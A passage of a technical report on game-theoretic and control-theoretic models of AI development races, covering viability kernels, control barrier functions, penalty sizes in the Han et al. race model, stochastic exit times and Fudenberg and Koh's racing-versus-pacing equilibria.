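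Proving permanence takes only a finite number of checks, one for each state where some strategy is missing and the shares of the strategies stay constant. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that the system is permanent if a single mixture of all the strategies earns more against each of these states than the population there earns against itself. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win earns *b*, a loss earns −*a* and a tie earns nothing. The only states to check are those where everyone makes the same move, and everyone then earns zero. An even mixture of the three moves earns (*b* − *a*)/3 against any of them, so no move dies out if *b* is greater than *a*. If *b* is less than *a*, almost every path spirals out towards the edge, where one move after another nearly disappears.

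Permanence applies to every mixed starting point, whereas a trapping region applies only to those inside it. But permanence gives no control over where the closed set lies or what happens before the system reaches it. For example, when skipping safety work against a careful rival earns 5, the earlier fine of 2 makes the industry permanent, although an industry that starts outside the safe region may still pass through disaster before entering it. Permanence also protects careless strategies as much as careful ones, which a regulator would not want.

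Random shocks weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. According to *Robust permanence and impermanence for stochastic replicator dynamics* (2008), a permanent system with a little random noise in its payoffs spends most of its time near the states where it would have ended up without noise. The noise has no upper limit, so it can occasionally push the system much further from those states.

*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives an explicit boundary for a population that evolves under the replicator dynamics. Each member follows a fixed sequence of moves and starts again whenever a partner's move differs from its own. The paper compares members who always defect with members who defect until the last move of the sequence and cooperate from then on. Whether the always-defecting group grows relative to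 the other depends only on the ratio of its share to the other's. If that ratio starts below a critical value, it keeps falling, so the population never ends up with everybody defecting.

The critical ratio is 1.42 when the payoffs are 5 for exploiting a partner, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, sequences are three moves long, and the discount factor is 0.9. About 59 per cent of possible starting points are below this ratio. That proportion approaches 100 per cent as sequences get longer and players more patient, unless some partnerships restart by accident. A population at the critical ratio moves along the boundary, so a small shock could carry it across. Even a population that avoids universal defection may settle on sequences with many rounds of defection before cooperation begins.

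### When someone can steer

Viability theory adds a controller who can intervene once play is under way. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) develops it for economies and other large systems whose future nobody can predict. Such a system can move in several directions from any state, and the question is whether some choice of controls keeps it within given limits. In Aubin's example, the controls are prices, and consumers change their purchases by fixed rules. As long as nobody spends more than they earn, some path of prices keeps total consumption within the available supply.

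The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy can keep the system inside the safe region indefinitely. It is usually smaller than the safe region, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) notes for fisheries and other ecosystems. To see why, suppose that AI capability may exceed the level that safety work can support by at most 10 points. This gap is growing by *v* points a month, and a regulator can reduce *v* by no more than 0.5 each month. If *v* is 2, stopping takes four months, during which the gap grows by 4. In general it grows by *v*² before it stops, so the kernel consists of the states where

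gap + *v*² ≤ 10.

An industry with a gap of 7 that is growing by 2 a month is within the limit of 10 today, but even the hardest braking lets the gap reach 11. Aubin advises changing the current policy only when the system reaches the boundary. In this example, that has to be the boundary of the kernel, because a regulator who waits for the gap to reach 10 acts far too late.

Aubin allows another response at the boundary: enlarging the permitted region. This makes sense if the limit is a budget, or if faster safety work has made larger capabilities safe. It does not help if the limit marks where real harm begins. If neither response works, Aubin says the system "dies".

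Uncertainty shrinks the kernel. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) counts a state as safe only if a single strategy keeps the system inside the region in every scenario considered possible. If the regulator's braking power might be only 0.25 instead of 0.5, the stopping distance could double. The condition becomes gap + 2*v*² ≤ 10, and an industry whose gap grows by 2 a month has to start braking at a gap of 2 instead of 6.

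*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) calculates which states several learning programs can keep safe, but it assumes they all follow a joint policy. Competing companies have no joint policy unless they agree on one or a government imposes it. The existence of a good policy is therefore a weaker guarantee than a trapping region, where the companies' own incentives keep development inside it.

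### Intervening as little as possible

A viability kernel shows whether a good policy exists. Control barrier functions, which engineers use for cars and walking robots, also help to choose one. Let *h* measure how far the system is inside the safe region, so that it is zero at the boundary and negative outside. Nagumo's condition restricts the system only at the boundary. Ames and colleagues extend it to the whole region by requiring that *h* never fall faster than *α*(*h*), where *α* is an increasing function that is zero at the boundary. The system may therefore move quickly towards the boundary when it is far inside, but the limit on its speed falls as it gets closer. At each moment the controller makes the smallest change to normal operation that satisfies this condition.

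Applied to the fine on skipping safety work, this gives a sliding scale. Let the safe region again be a share *x* of at most 30 per cent, and let the share rise no faster than 0.3 − *x* per unit of time. Skipping against a careful rival earns 5, so without a fine skipping is ahead by 1 + *x*. Under the replicator dynamics, the smallest sufficient fine is

1 + *x* − (0.3 − *x*) / (*x*(1 − *x*)).

Below about 15 per cent this is negative and no fine is needed. The fine is 0.58 at a share of 20 per cent, 0.98 at 25 per cent and 1.3 at 30 per cent. If a shock takes the share to 35 per cent, the fine rises to 1.57 and pushes the share back down. Ames and colleagues stress this ability to return, because noise and errors in the model can force a real system out of its safe region.

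The drawback of minimal intervention is that the share rises towards 30 per cent and stays just below it, whereas the flat fine of 2 held it at 20 per cent. The sliding scale also depends on accurate payoffs. If skipping against a careful rival actually earns 5.5, a fine of 1.3 is too small at the boundary, and the share rises to about 37 per cent before the growing fine stops it. Harm starts at 40 per cent, so the margin is just large enough. The flat fine would have worked for any payoff below 6.

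### Where these methods fail

All of these methods require some knowledge of how the players adjust. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could test the algorithms of automated road users before allowing them on the road. AI companies do not submit the rules they use to set their safety budgets, and probably have no fixed rules. A regulator cannot learn how they adjust by sampling either, because that would mean putting the industry at the edge of the safe region to see which way it moves. But the regulator needs to know only the direction of movement at the boundary, and a large enough fine can determine that direction.

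The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of strategies. With five values in each direction, as in the traffic test, four players require 1,000 points and ten players require 39 million, which would take more than two years at the speed of that test. Viability kernels are also hard to compute. Ninin and Jaulin can enclose one between guaranteed inner and outer limits, but their software handles only two-dimensional problems. Simple structure can greatly reduce the number of checks. If each company's adjustment always falls as any rival's strategy rises, as in the two-firm model, the worst case on each face is at a known corner, and ten companies require only 20 checks. Treating all developers as alike makes the share who skip the only variable and reduces the boundary to a single point, but it ignores the possibility that one large company matters more than ten small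 ones.

Strong influence between players can destroy a trapping region. In the two-firm model, the box fails if each unit of firm 2's output lowers firm 1's price by about 0.67 or more, instead of 0.2. At 0.7, firm 1 starts to cut its output below its lower limit of 0.15 when firm 2 produces 0.3, even though the equilibrium is still inside the box. Reducing that limit to 0.1 repairs the box. At 2 or more, no change to the limits works, because a box that traps play must contain an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium has firm 1 producing zero or less. In a race, each company's best speed depends heavily on its rivals' speed, so a regulator who weakens that dependence may achieve more than one who looks for a better boundary.

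Finally, the viability kernel can be empty. Suppose that in the example of the 10-point gap, developers beyond the regulator's reach add at least 0.1 points a month, however hard the regulator brakes. The gap then passes 10 within 100 months from any starting point. *The method of characteristics revisited* gives the general result that if a closed, bounded region has an empty viability kernel, every path leaves it within some fixed time. The regulator can influence when the gap passes 10 within that limit, but it would have to bring those developers under control or speed up safety work by at least 0.1 points a month to stay inside the region for good.

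## How strong the deterrent must be in a model of an AI race

The fine of 2 in the earlier examples kept the industry inside the safe region, but the payoffs were invented, so the figure is a poor guide to how large a real fine would need to be. A better estimate starts from what a developer gains by skipping safety work, which is mainly speed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds a model around this gain, and several later papers extend it.

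### A race for one prize

Two developers compete over *W* rounds. In each round, a developer either does its safety work, which costs *c*, and advances at speed 1, or skips it and advances at a higher speed, *s*. The two share revenue *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. A developer that always skips has a probability *p*ᵣ of a setback that wipes out everything it earned, and one that skips half the time has half that probability.

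The papers mostly use *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000 and *s* = 1.5, so a careful developer needs 100 rounds and an unsafe one about 67. A simplified version of the payoffs, averaged per round, comes from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. With these values it gives the developer on the left:

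| | Rival is careful | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | *B*/2*W* − *c* + *b*/2 = 51 | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) = 152.4(1 − *p*ᵣ) | (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) = 77(1 − *p*ᵣ) |

The developers' payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize. When both are careful, they get 50 a round from the prize and 1 from revenue after costs. When one is unsafe and the other is careful, the unsafe developer takes the whole prize and the careful one gets 0.6 a round.

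Developers as a group earn more by being careful if 51 is greater than 77(1 − *p*ᵣ). For a large prize, this simplifies to *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. Han and colleagues test which behaviour spreads by simulating 100 developers who tend to copy those earning more and occasionally choose at random. Careful work is more likely to spread if a lone careful developer has a better chance of taking over an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer has of taking over a careful one. In a large population, this happens when careful developers earn more than unsafe ones in an even mixture of the two, which simplifies to *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

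With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are at 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe work spreads and gives the group a higher payoff than careful work. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where careful work spreads and gives the group the higher payoff. In the dilemma zone between them, unsafe work spreads even though all developers would get a higher payoff if they were careful.

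More competitors make the dilemma worse, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. With *N* teams, the upper boundary is 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five teams, it is 0.94. Making careful rivals share the damage from a setback doesn't change either boundary, since a careful developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose.

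Getting caught also matters little in a short race if the only punishment is losing that round's revenue. In a race lasting a million rounds, revenue outweighs the prize, and the risk of getting caught becomes the main restraint. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in such a long race.

### What the zones measure

That advice depends on the model's measure of social welfare, which is the developers' average earnings and leaves out any harm a setback does to the public. If skipping safety work could cause a disaster for everyone else, a race in the innovation zone may need regulation as much as one in the dilemma zone.

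The lower boundary also depends on counting earnings per round. Over a whole race, two careful developers earn 5,100 each and two unsafe ones earn 5,133(1 − *p*ᵣ) each, so careful work is better for the group once the setback risk *p*ᵣ exceeds 1 per cent. The innovation zone reaches up to 0.33 only because unsafe developers finish a third sooner and the model counts their earnings as if they could start another race immediately. That assumption is a poor fit for a single race to the most powerful AI, though it may suit a series of ordinary products.

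The compliance zone does not provide an avoidance guarantee either. At a setback risk of 0.9, a careful developer earns only 0.6 against an unsafe rival, while an unsafe developer earns 7.7 against the same rival. Under the replicator dynamics, unsafe work spreads if more than 83 per cent of developers start out unsafe. If developers sometimes choose at random, an industry above the upper boundary is more likely to be mostly safe than mostly unsafe in the long run, but it may stay mostly unsafe for a long time first.

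### Punishments, rewards and promises

In the 2020 paper by Han and colleagues, careful developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher. If it reduces both speeds by 1, the punisher stops completely, while the unsafe rival continues at 0.5 and still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67. Even this lowers the upper boundary of the dilemma zone from 0.78 to 0.60 for a developer that punishes. If the punishment stops both developers, the dilemma zone disappears.

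Punishment that is effective and barely slows the punisher also suppresses unsafe work in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem. If a careful developer gives up 1.5 of its own speed to raise a careful partner's speed by 3, the upper boundary for rewarders drops to 0.44. But rewarders always earn less than careful developers who accept rewards and give none, so rewarding stays rare. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when it is clearly high. If outsiders bear the damage, the argument for waiting is much weaker, because too little regulation may do far more harm than the loss of income from too much.

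Promises are another way to deal with an unknown risk, because the regulator does not have to know how high the risk is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can sign an agreement to be careful, where only signatories who break it face sanctions. Signatories skip safety work when a rival refuses to sign. At a setback risk of 0.6, two signatories earn 51 each, less a small cost of signing, while any pair with a non-signatory earns 30.8 each, so signing spreads. At a risk of 0.2, pairs with a non-signatory earn 61.6 each, so refusing to sign spreads instead.

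The arrangement still needs an effective sanction, because at a risk of 0.6 a signatory that cheats earns about 61 before punishment. It also fits badly with a fixed boundary. Signatories pressure holdouts by becoming unsafe themselves, so one refusal can lead to more than one additional unsafe developer.

Regulators must also have a reason to enforce the sanctions. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users and regulators to a model of AI developers and finds that trustworthy development requires regulators to have an incentive to do their job. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide how closely to monitor developers and finds that unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak.

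Regulation can be less necessary when some developers face many more rivals than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks where a few compete with many rivals and most with only a few. The part of the dilemma zone that needed regulation shrank but did not disappear. Well-connected developers tended to be careful in short races, and making some of them permanently careful led much of the population to become careful too. The benefit mostly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals. It also depends on imitation among about a thousand developers, far more than compete to build the most capable AI.

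The dilemma also remains when developers can react to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) models a race with the same revenue and costs but a smaller prize and an average of nine rounds. Some developers in this version copy their rival's last move. When developers strongly tend to imitate successful strategies, those who are always unsafe do best at a maximum risk of 0.1. At 0.6, the most successful developers start unsafe and then copy their rival. Those who start carefully and then copy do best only at 0.9.

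All these models describe the industry narrowly. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting users and other social pressures. If several AI companies can prosper side by side, the prize for finishing first is smaller, so a weaker deterrent is enough.

### The size of the penalty

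The following calculation is not from Han and colleagues. It applies the replicator dynamics to their payoffs and adds a penalty, measured per round like the payoffs, for every developer that skips safety work. As before, *x* is the share of unsafe developers. At a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer earns 60.96 against a careful rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one. Its advantage over a careful developer is therefore

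(60.96 − 51)(1 − *x*) + (30.8 − 0.6)*x* = 9.96 + 20.24*x*.

Suppose the safe region is *x* ≤ 0.2. A trapping region requires the share to fall at the boundary, so the expected penalty must exceed the advantage there, which is 14.0. If the regulator catches half of the violations, the fine must exceed 28. For careful work to win from every starting point, the expected penalty must exceed 30.2, the advantage when everyone is unsafe.

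| Setback risk | Advantage of unsafe work | Expected penalty to hold *x* at 0.2 | Fine if half are caught | Expected penalty for careful work to win from any start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40.44 + 5.16*x* | 41.5 | 82.9 | 45.6 |
| 0.5 | 25.20 + 12.70*x* | 27.7 | 55.5 | 37.9 |
| 0.6 | 9.96 + 20.24*x* | 14.0 | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| 0.7 | −5.28 + 27.78*x* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 22.5 |

A penalty of 14 per round is about 27 per cent of what a careful developer earns against a careful rival. Over the 67 rounds of an unsafe developer's race, it totals 934, or 9 per cent of the prize. The per-round penalty is also three and a half times the revenue both developers share in a round, so a regulator who set fines in proportion to current sales could easily set them too low. Doubling the prize doubles the necessary penalty to 28. Raising the speed of unsafe work from 1.5 to 2 increases it to 32, which matters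 if AI speeds up AI research but not safety work.

The calculation also assumes that a developer can pay the fine after a setback. If a setback bankrupts the developer, the regulator can collect only in the 40 per cent of cases without a setback. The fine must then exceed 35 if the regulator detects every violation and 70 if it detects half of them.

Like the earlier fine of 2, a penalty of 15 that applies only when *x* is above 0.2 keeps the share close to the boundary. If the regulator charges 15 at every level of *x*, an industry that starts inside the region becomes entirely careful, and nobody pays after that. With known payoffs, keeping the industry inside a region therefore has little advantage over aiming for one where everyone is careful. Both penalties fail when the share is above about 0.25, because the advantage of unsafe work then exceeds 15 and the share rises until every developer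 is unsafe.

A region is more attractive when the payoffs are uncertain, but uncertainty can also mean that the penalty must be much larger. If the setback risk might be as low as 0.4, the penalty has to exceed 41.5 instead of 14.0. A lower risk requires a larger penalty because fear of a setback also deters developers, and the penalty has to make up for the lost deterrence. If the regulator set the penalty at 15 and the risk turned out to be 0.4, unsafe work would be worthwhile for developers at every value of *x*, and the boundary would not hold. Han and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the risk of a new technology may become clear only after many people use it, when it may be too late to regulate.

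At a setback risk of 0.7, by contrast, the race can end in two ways, as in the first invented game. Unsafe work dies out without intervention if the share of unsafe developers starts below 0.19, compared with one third in that game. A risk of 0.7 is still inside the dilemma zone, where Han and colleagues expect unsafe work to prevail in the long run. For large prizes, a careful industry can resist a few unsafe developers once the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 0.67 here. A regulator guarding a region would care more about the 0.67 threshold than about the one at 0.78.

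### When there are only five developers

Smooth changes in *x* make sense for a large population, but if only five developers matter, each is 20 per cent of the industry. A limit of 0.2 on *x* then allows exactly one unsafe developer.

Each developer competes only against the others, so a careful developer with one unsafe rival out of four faces a field that is 25 per cent unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.6, it would gain 15.0 by becoming unsafe too, slightly more than the 14.0 from the smooth calculation. Suppose the regulator sets a penalty of 16 at every level, and two developers become unsafe at once. Each of them has one unsafe rival and would do better to return to careful work. But each of the three careful developers has two unsafe rivals and would gain 20.1 by becoming unsafe, which is more than the penalty. If one developer chosen at random reconsiders first, there is a 60 per cent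 chance that a third becomes unsafe, after which none of them has a reason to return to careful work.

Even at a setback risk of 0.7, which looked safer, a single unsafe developer can spread unsafe work through an industry of five if there is no penalty. Unsafe work dies out when the share of developers doing it is below 0.19, but one developer in five is a share of 0.20. There is an 80 per cent chance that one of the other four reconsiders first and follows the unsafe developer, after which the whole industry becomes unsafe.

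### How long until the industry leaves the region

In the model so far, developers always choose the option with the higher payoff. Real companies sometimes choose otherwise because they change managers, misjudge their rivals or underestimate fines. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2015) explains that if every choice has some chance of being made, any stable state is only temporary. A penalty can then lengthen the expected time until the industry leaves the safe region, but it can't guarantee that the industry never leaves.

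To see how long that might be, suppose that each of *N* developers reconsiders about once a year, one at a time, and makes the less profitable choice 5 per cent of the time. A penalty above 30.2 applies at every level, so careful work always pays better at a setback risk of 0.6. With *k* unsafe developers, the next decision adds one with probability *u*ₖ = 0.05(1 − *k*/*N*) and removes one with probability *d*ₖ = 0.95*k*/*N*. The expected number of decisions before the count first rises from *k* to *k* + 1 is

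*h*ₖ = (1 + *d*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁) / *u*ₖ, starting with *h*₀ = 1/*u*₀.

This is a simple case of the general formulas in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). With five developers, the first lapse comes after 20 decisions on average, and it takes another 120 before two developers are lapsing at once. The industry therefore crosses the 20 per cent boundary after an average of 140 decisions, or 28 years.

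| Number of developers | Expected time until more than 20 per cent are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28 years |
| 10 | 42 years |
| 20 | 121 years |
| 50 | about 5,000 years |

Large populations are far safer because many developers would have to make mistakes at nearly the same time, so an industry with five leading developers gets little of this protection. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) shows the same pattern in games with two stable outcomes. A simulated population of 50 occasionally jumps between them, but these jumps become very rare as the population grows. According to *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, waiting times may grow exponentially only in larger populations.

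Chance also changes the comparison between the two ways of charging the penalty. If the regulator charges it only when more than one of the five developers is unsafe, one developer will usually be unsafe, and a single mistake by another is enough to cross the boundary. The expected time before a crossing falls from 28 years to about 5, and the probability of crossing within ten years rises from 29 to 86 per cent. If developers make mistakes only 1 per cent of the time, the expected times are 540 and 25 years. Fewer mistakes help an entirely careful industry much more because it crosses only when two developers are unsafe at once. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) describes a similar weakness in games that settle at a mixture of strategies, where the mixture lasts a long time but a large fluctuation eventually ends it.

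The assumption that every mistake is equally likely is probably too simple. In one of the rules that Sandholm and Staudigl study, a choice becomes less likely the more payoff a player loses by making it. Under that rule, raising the penalty above the minimum still helps because it makes lapses rarer. But a flat penalty may not slow a takeover that has already begun. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, study games where one strategy's advantage changes linearly with the number of players using it, as it does here. If payoffs influence imitation only weakly, the time a successful takeover needs depends on the slope of that line. A flat penalty lowers the line without changing its slope, so takeovers become less likely but no slower. That result may not apply to this race, because the prize is so large that payoffs may influence developers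 too strongly.

Frequent random changes of strategy can even remove the careful end. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2015) studies populations with two stable mixtures, each dominated by one strategy. When random changes are rare, the population stays near one mixture for a long time before switching to the other. In one of the paper's examples, both mixtures disappear once more than about 8.6 per cent of new members adopt the opposite strategy from their parent, and the population settles at an even split between the two strategies. An AI race that behaved this way, with a limit of 20 per cent, would be outside the safe region most of the time.

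The average exit time can also mislead. *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs* (2026) studies games with fluctuating payoffs. In some of them, the average exit time is infinite even though some simulated populations leave early. One case with a finite average even appeared to last longer in simulations than one with an infinite average. The chance of leaving the region within a stated period is more informative for a regulator. With five developers and an average exit time of 28 years, the chance of leaving within the first ten years was still 29 per cent.

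## Whether competitors would hold back without being forced

Companies would need no penalty if they slowed down voluntarily. A disaster that ended the industry would also end their profits, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. Economists and philosophers who have modelled this incentive disagree about whether it is strong enough, largely because they make different assumptions about how the danger changes when one company slows down and its rival does not.

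### A race in which the leader sets the danger

In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A company's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold described earlier rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Once the higher of the two capabilities passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment. The rate at which disasters strike is called the hazard, and it stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, company 1 earns

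e^(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂)

per unit of time, and company 2 earns the same with the subscripts exchanged. Here *α* is greater than *β*, so a company gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains on balance if both advance equally. Both discount future profits at a rate *r*.

The danger depends only on the leading company's capability. A company that is behind can therefore race without adding to the danger, and a leader above the threshold remains dangerous even while it pauses.

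Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both companies always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. Under pacing, the company that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, sometimes after racing a little further first. Companies level on the threshold advance together at speed *g*. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

In the simplest case, the hazard *λ* is the same at every distance above the threshold. Each unit of current profit is then worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if the competitors race together from the threshold and 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if they pace together. Pacing together is worth more if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A leader whose rival keeps racing slows down only if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*. This cutoff is higher because the leader gives up its own growth without getting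 a slower rival in return. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three ranges.

| Hazard | What Fudenberg and Koh prove |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has level companies pacing forever |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

The equilibria in the table are Markov perfect, meaning that each company sets its speed by a rule that depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and neither could gain by changing its rule, wherever they start. If the hazard varies with distance, the table still applies with an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

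Suppose that racing adds 20 per cent a year to a company's profit, that a racing rival takes away 10 per cent, and that companies discount the future at 30 per cent a year. The cutoffs are then hazards of 1 and 2 per cent a year if safety work moves at 90 per cent of top speed, and 4 and 8 per cent if it moves at 60 per cent. Faster safety work makes restraint easier because companies give up less by waiting for it. Restraint is also easier for patient companies if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst of the danger then comes late in the race.

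In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up with only 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout, but that loss is enough to keep the leader from slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem is narrower than their description of pacing as the only pattern that survives in the top range. Always racing fails as an equilibrium because a company that already had a lead would prefer to slow down. This doesn't rule out other equilibria in which level companies keep racing. When the companies are level, one that slows down alone does not reduce the danger, because its rival becomes the leader.

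### How long companies would wait

Even under the pacing profile, self-interest keeps companies inside a safe region only if they start in it or close to it. Companies that start too far above the threshold race forever, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and would be in danger the whole time anyway. With the profit figures above and safety at 90 per cent of top speed, companies that are level with each other and face a hazard of 1.5 per cent a year wait only if safety can catch up within about 12 weeks. At a hazard of 5 per cent they wait for up to a year and a half, and at 10 per cent for up to two and a half years.

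Companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when each company would rather pace forever than race from any point on the path. But a single lapse would start a permanent race. Under the pacing profile, by contrast, a leader that went too fast would stop and wait, provided it had not gone too far.

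Companies can also cooperate in unsafe ways. If *α* is greater than *r* + *λ* and the hazard is in the middle range, they can take turns, with one racing ahead while the other waits. Both earn more this way than by pacing, but they operate above the threshold, where a disaster can happen.

### Capabilities kept secret until release

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models internally and release them after a fixed delay. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes known to the rival only when it is released. A company that races secretly can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

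In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is impossible at low hazards and possible at high ones, however long it takes a rival to see a company racing and respond. In between, pacing is possible only if that delay is short enough. With the same profit figures, a hazard of 1.1 per cent a year allows a delay of at most six months, while 1.5 per cent allows more than three years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposals. Disclosure helps in this model because a company gains less by starting to race if it knows its rival would see this and race too.

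### A ceiling on the risk of disaster

Between the cutoffs, the model doesn't determine whether companies will race or pace. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for a limit on the risk that holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither company could gain by changing its plan, whatever has happened so far. Plans can depend on everything that has happened, so the limit must also cover equilibria that involve threats or turn-taking.

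The result requires that the companies start level on the threshold, that *g* is greater than 1/2, and that *r* is greater than *α*. Let *H*(*t*) be the cumulative hazard that racing would build up by date *t*, which is the integral of the hazard over time. Then in every subgame-perfect equilibrium and for every date *t*,

probability of disaster by *t* ≤ 1 − e^(−*Z*(*t*)),

where *Z*(*t*) is the largest cumulative hazard *z* between 0 and *H*(*t*) for which *U*(*t*, *z*) ≥ *V*.

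Fudenberg and Koh derive *V*, a profit that each company can guarantee itself, in steps. A company can always guarantee itself the value of racing. It may do better by pausing for a while, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to limit the danger to both. Once each company can count on this higher profit later in the game, the same argument guarantees it still more at the start. Repeating the argument leads to *V*.

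*U*(*t*, *z*) is a ceiling on the two companies' average profit if the cumulative hazard reaches *z* by date *t*:

*U*(*t*, *z*) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−*rs*) *F*(*s*) e^(−max{0, *z* − *H*(*t*) + *H*(*s*)}) d*s* + e^(−*z*) ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−*rs*) *F*(*s*) d*s*.

Here *F*(*s*) is the highest possible average profit at date *s*, which is the larger of e^((*α*−*β*)*s*) and (e^(*αs*) + e^(−*βs*))/2. The formula assumes that the danger comes as late as possible before *t* and then stops, because that is the most profitable way to be exposed to that much danger. If the companies would still average less than *V*, at least one would get less than it could guarantee itself, so no equilibrium can be that dangerous.

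This is an avoidance claim because it covers every course of play that its assumptions allow. A regulator relying on it would not have to forecast whether the companies will race, pace, take turns or do something else. But it applies only if they play some equilibrium, so it doesn't cover companies that keep adjusting without reaching one.

The ceiling is usually very weak. Wherever it is an equilibrium for companies to always race, the ceiling has to be as high as the risk from racing, so it gives no protection in the lower two ranges. It also rises towards 100 per cent at late dates, because companies give little weight today to disasters in the distant future.

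The ceiling does not help much in the top range either. With the profit figures above, always racing stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 2 per cent a year. A calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas puts the ceiling below the risk of racing only when the hazard exceeds about 140 per cent a year. At that rate, disaster would come about eight and a half months after the crossing on average. At 300 per cent a year, the probability that racing leads to disaster within two years is 99.75 per cent, and the ceiling is only slightly lower, at 99.71 per cent.

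The bound on risk is tighter when speed matters less. Suppose that racing adds only 2 per cent a year to a company's profit and a rival's racing takes away 1 per cent. If racing carries a hazard of 30 per cent a year, the five-year risk is at most 63 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for racing. The bound is more useful for showing that such claims are possible than for reassurance, because it is tightest when rivalry is mild, while worries about an AI race assume that rivalry is intense.

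### When a slower rival can still cause a disaster

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes everyone safer for as long as it stays ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and both states lose *C* if the winner loses control.

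The outcome depends mainly on *C*. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, both racing and pausing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

When the states are level, *W* = 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas put the borders at *C* = 1.6 and *C* = 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, above 8.9 both pause, and in between either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three-way division. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the borders to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chance of winning by less. Reducing *W* to 0.7 instead, so that losing hurts less, lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

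A gap between the states changes what they do. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard's racing is harmless because danger comes only from the leading capability. Here the laggard may win, and its recklessness then puts everyone at risk. Which assumption is better probably depends on how close the laggard is and whether a less capable system can do catastrophic damage.

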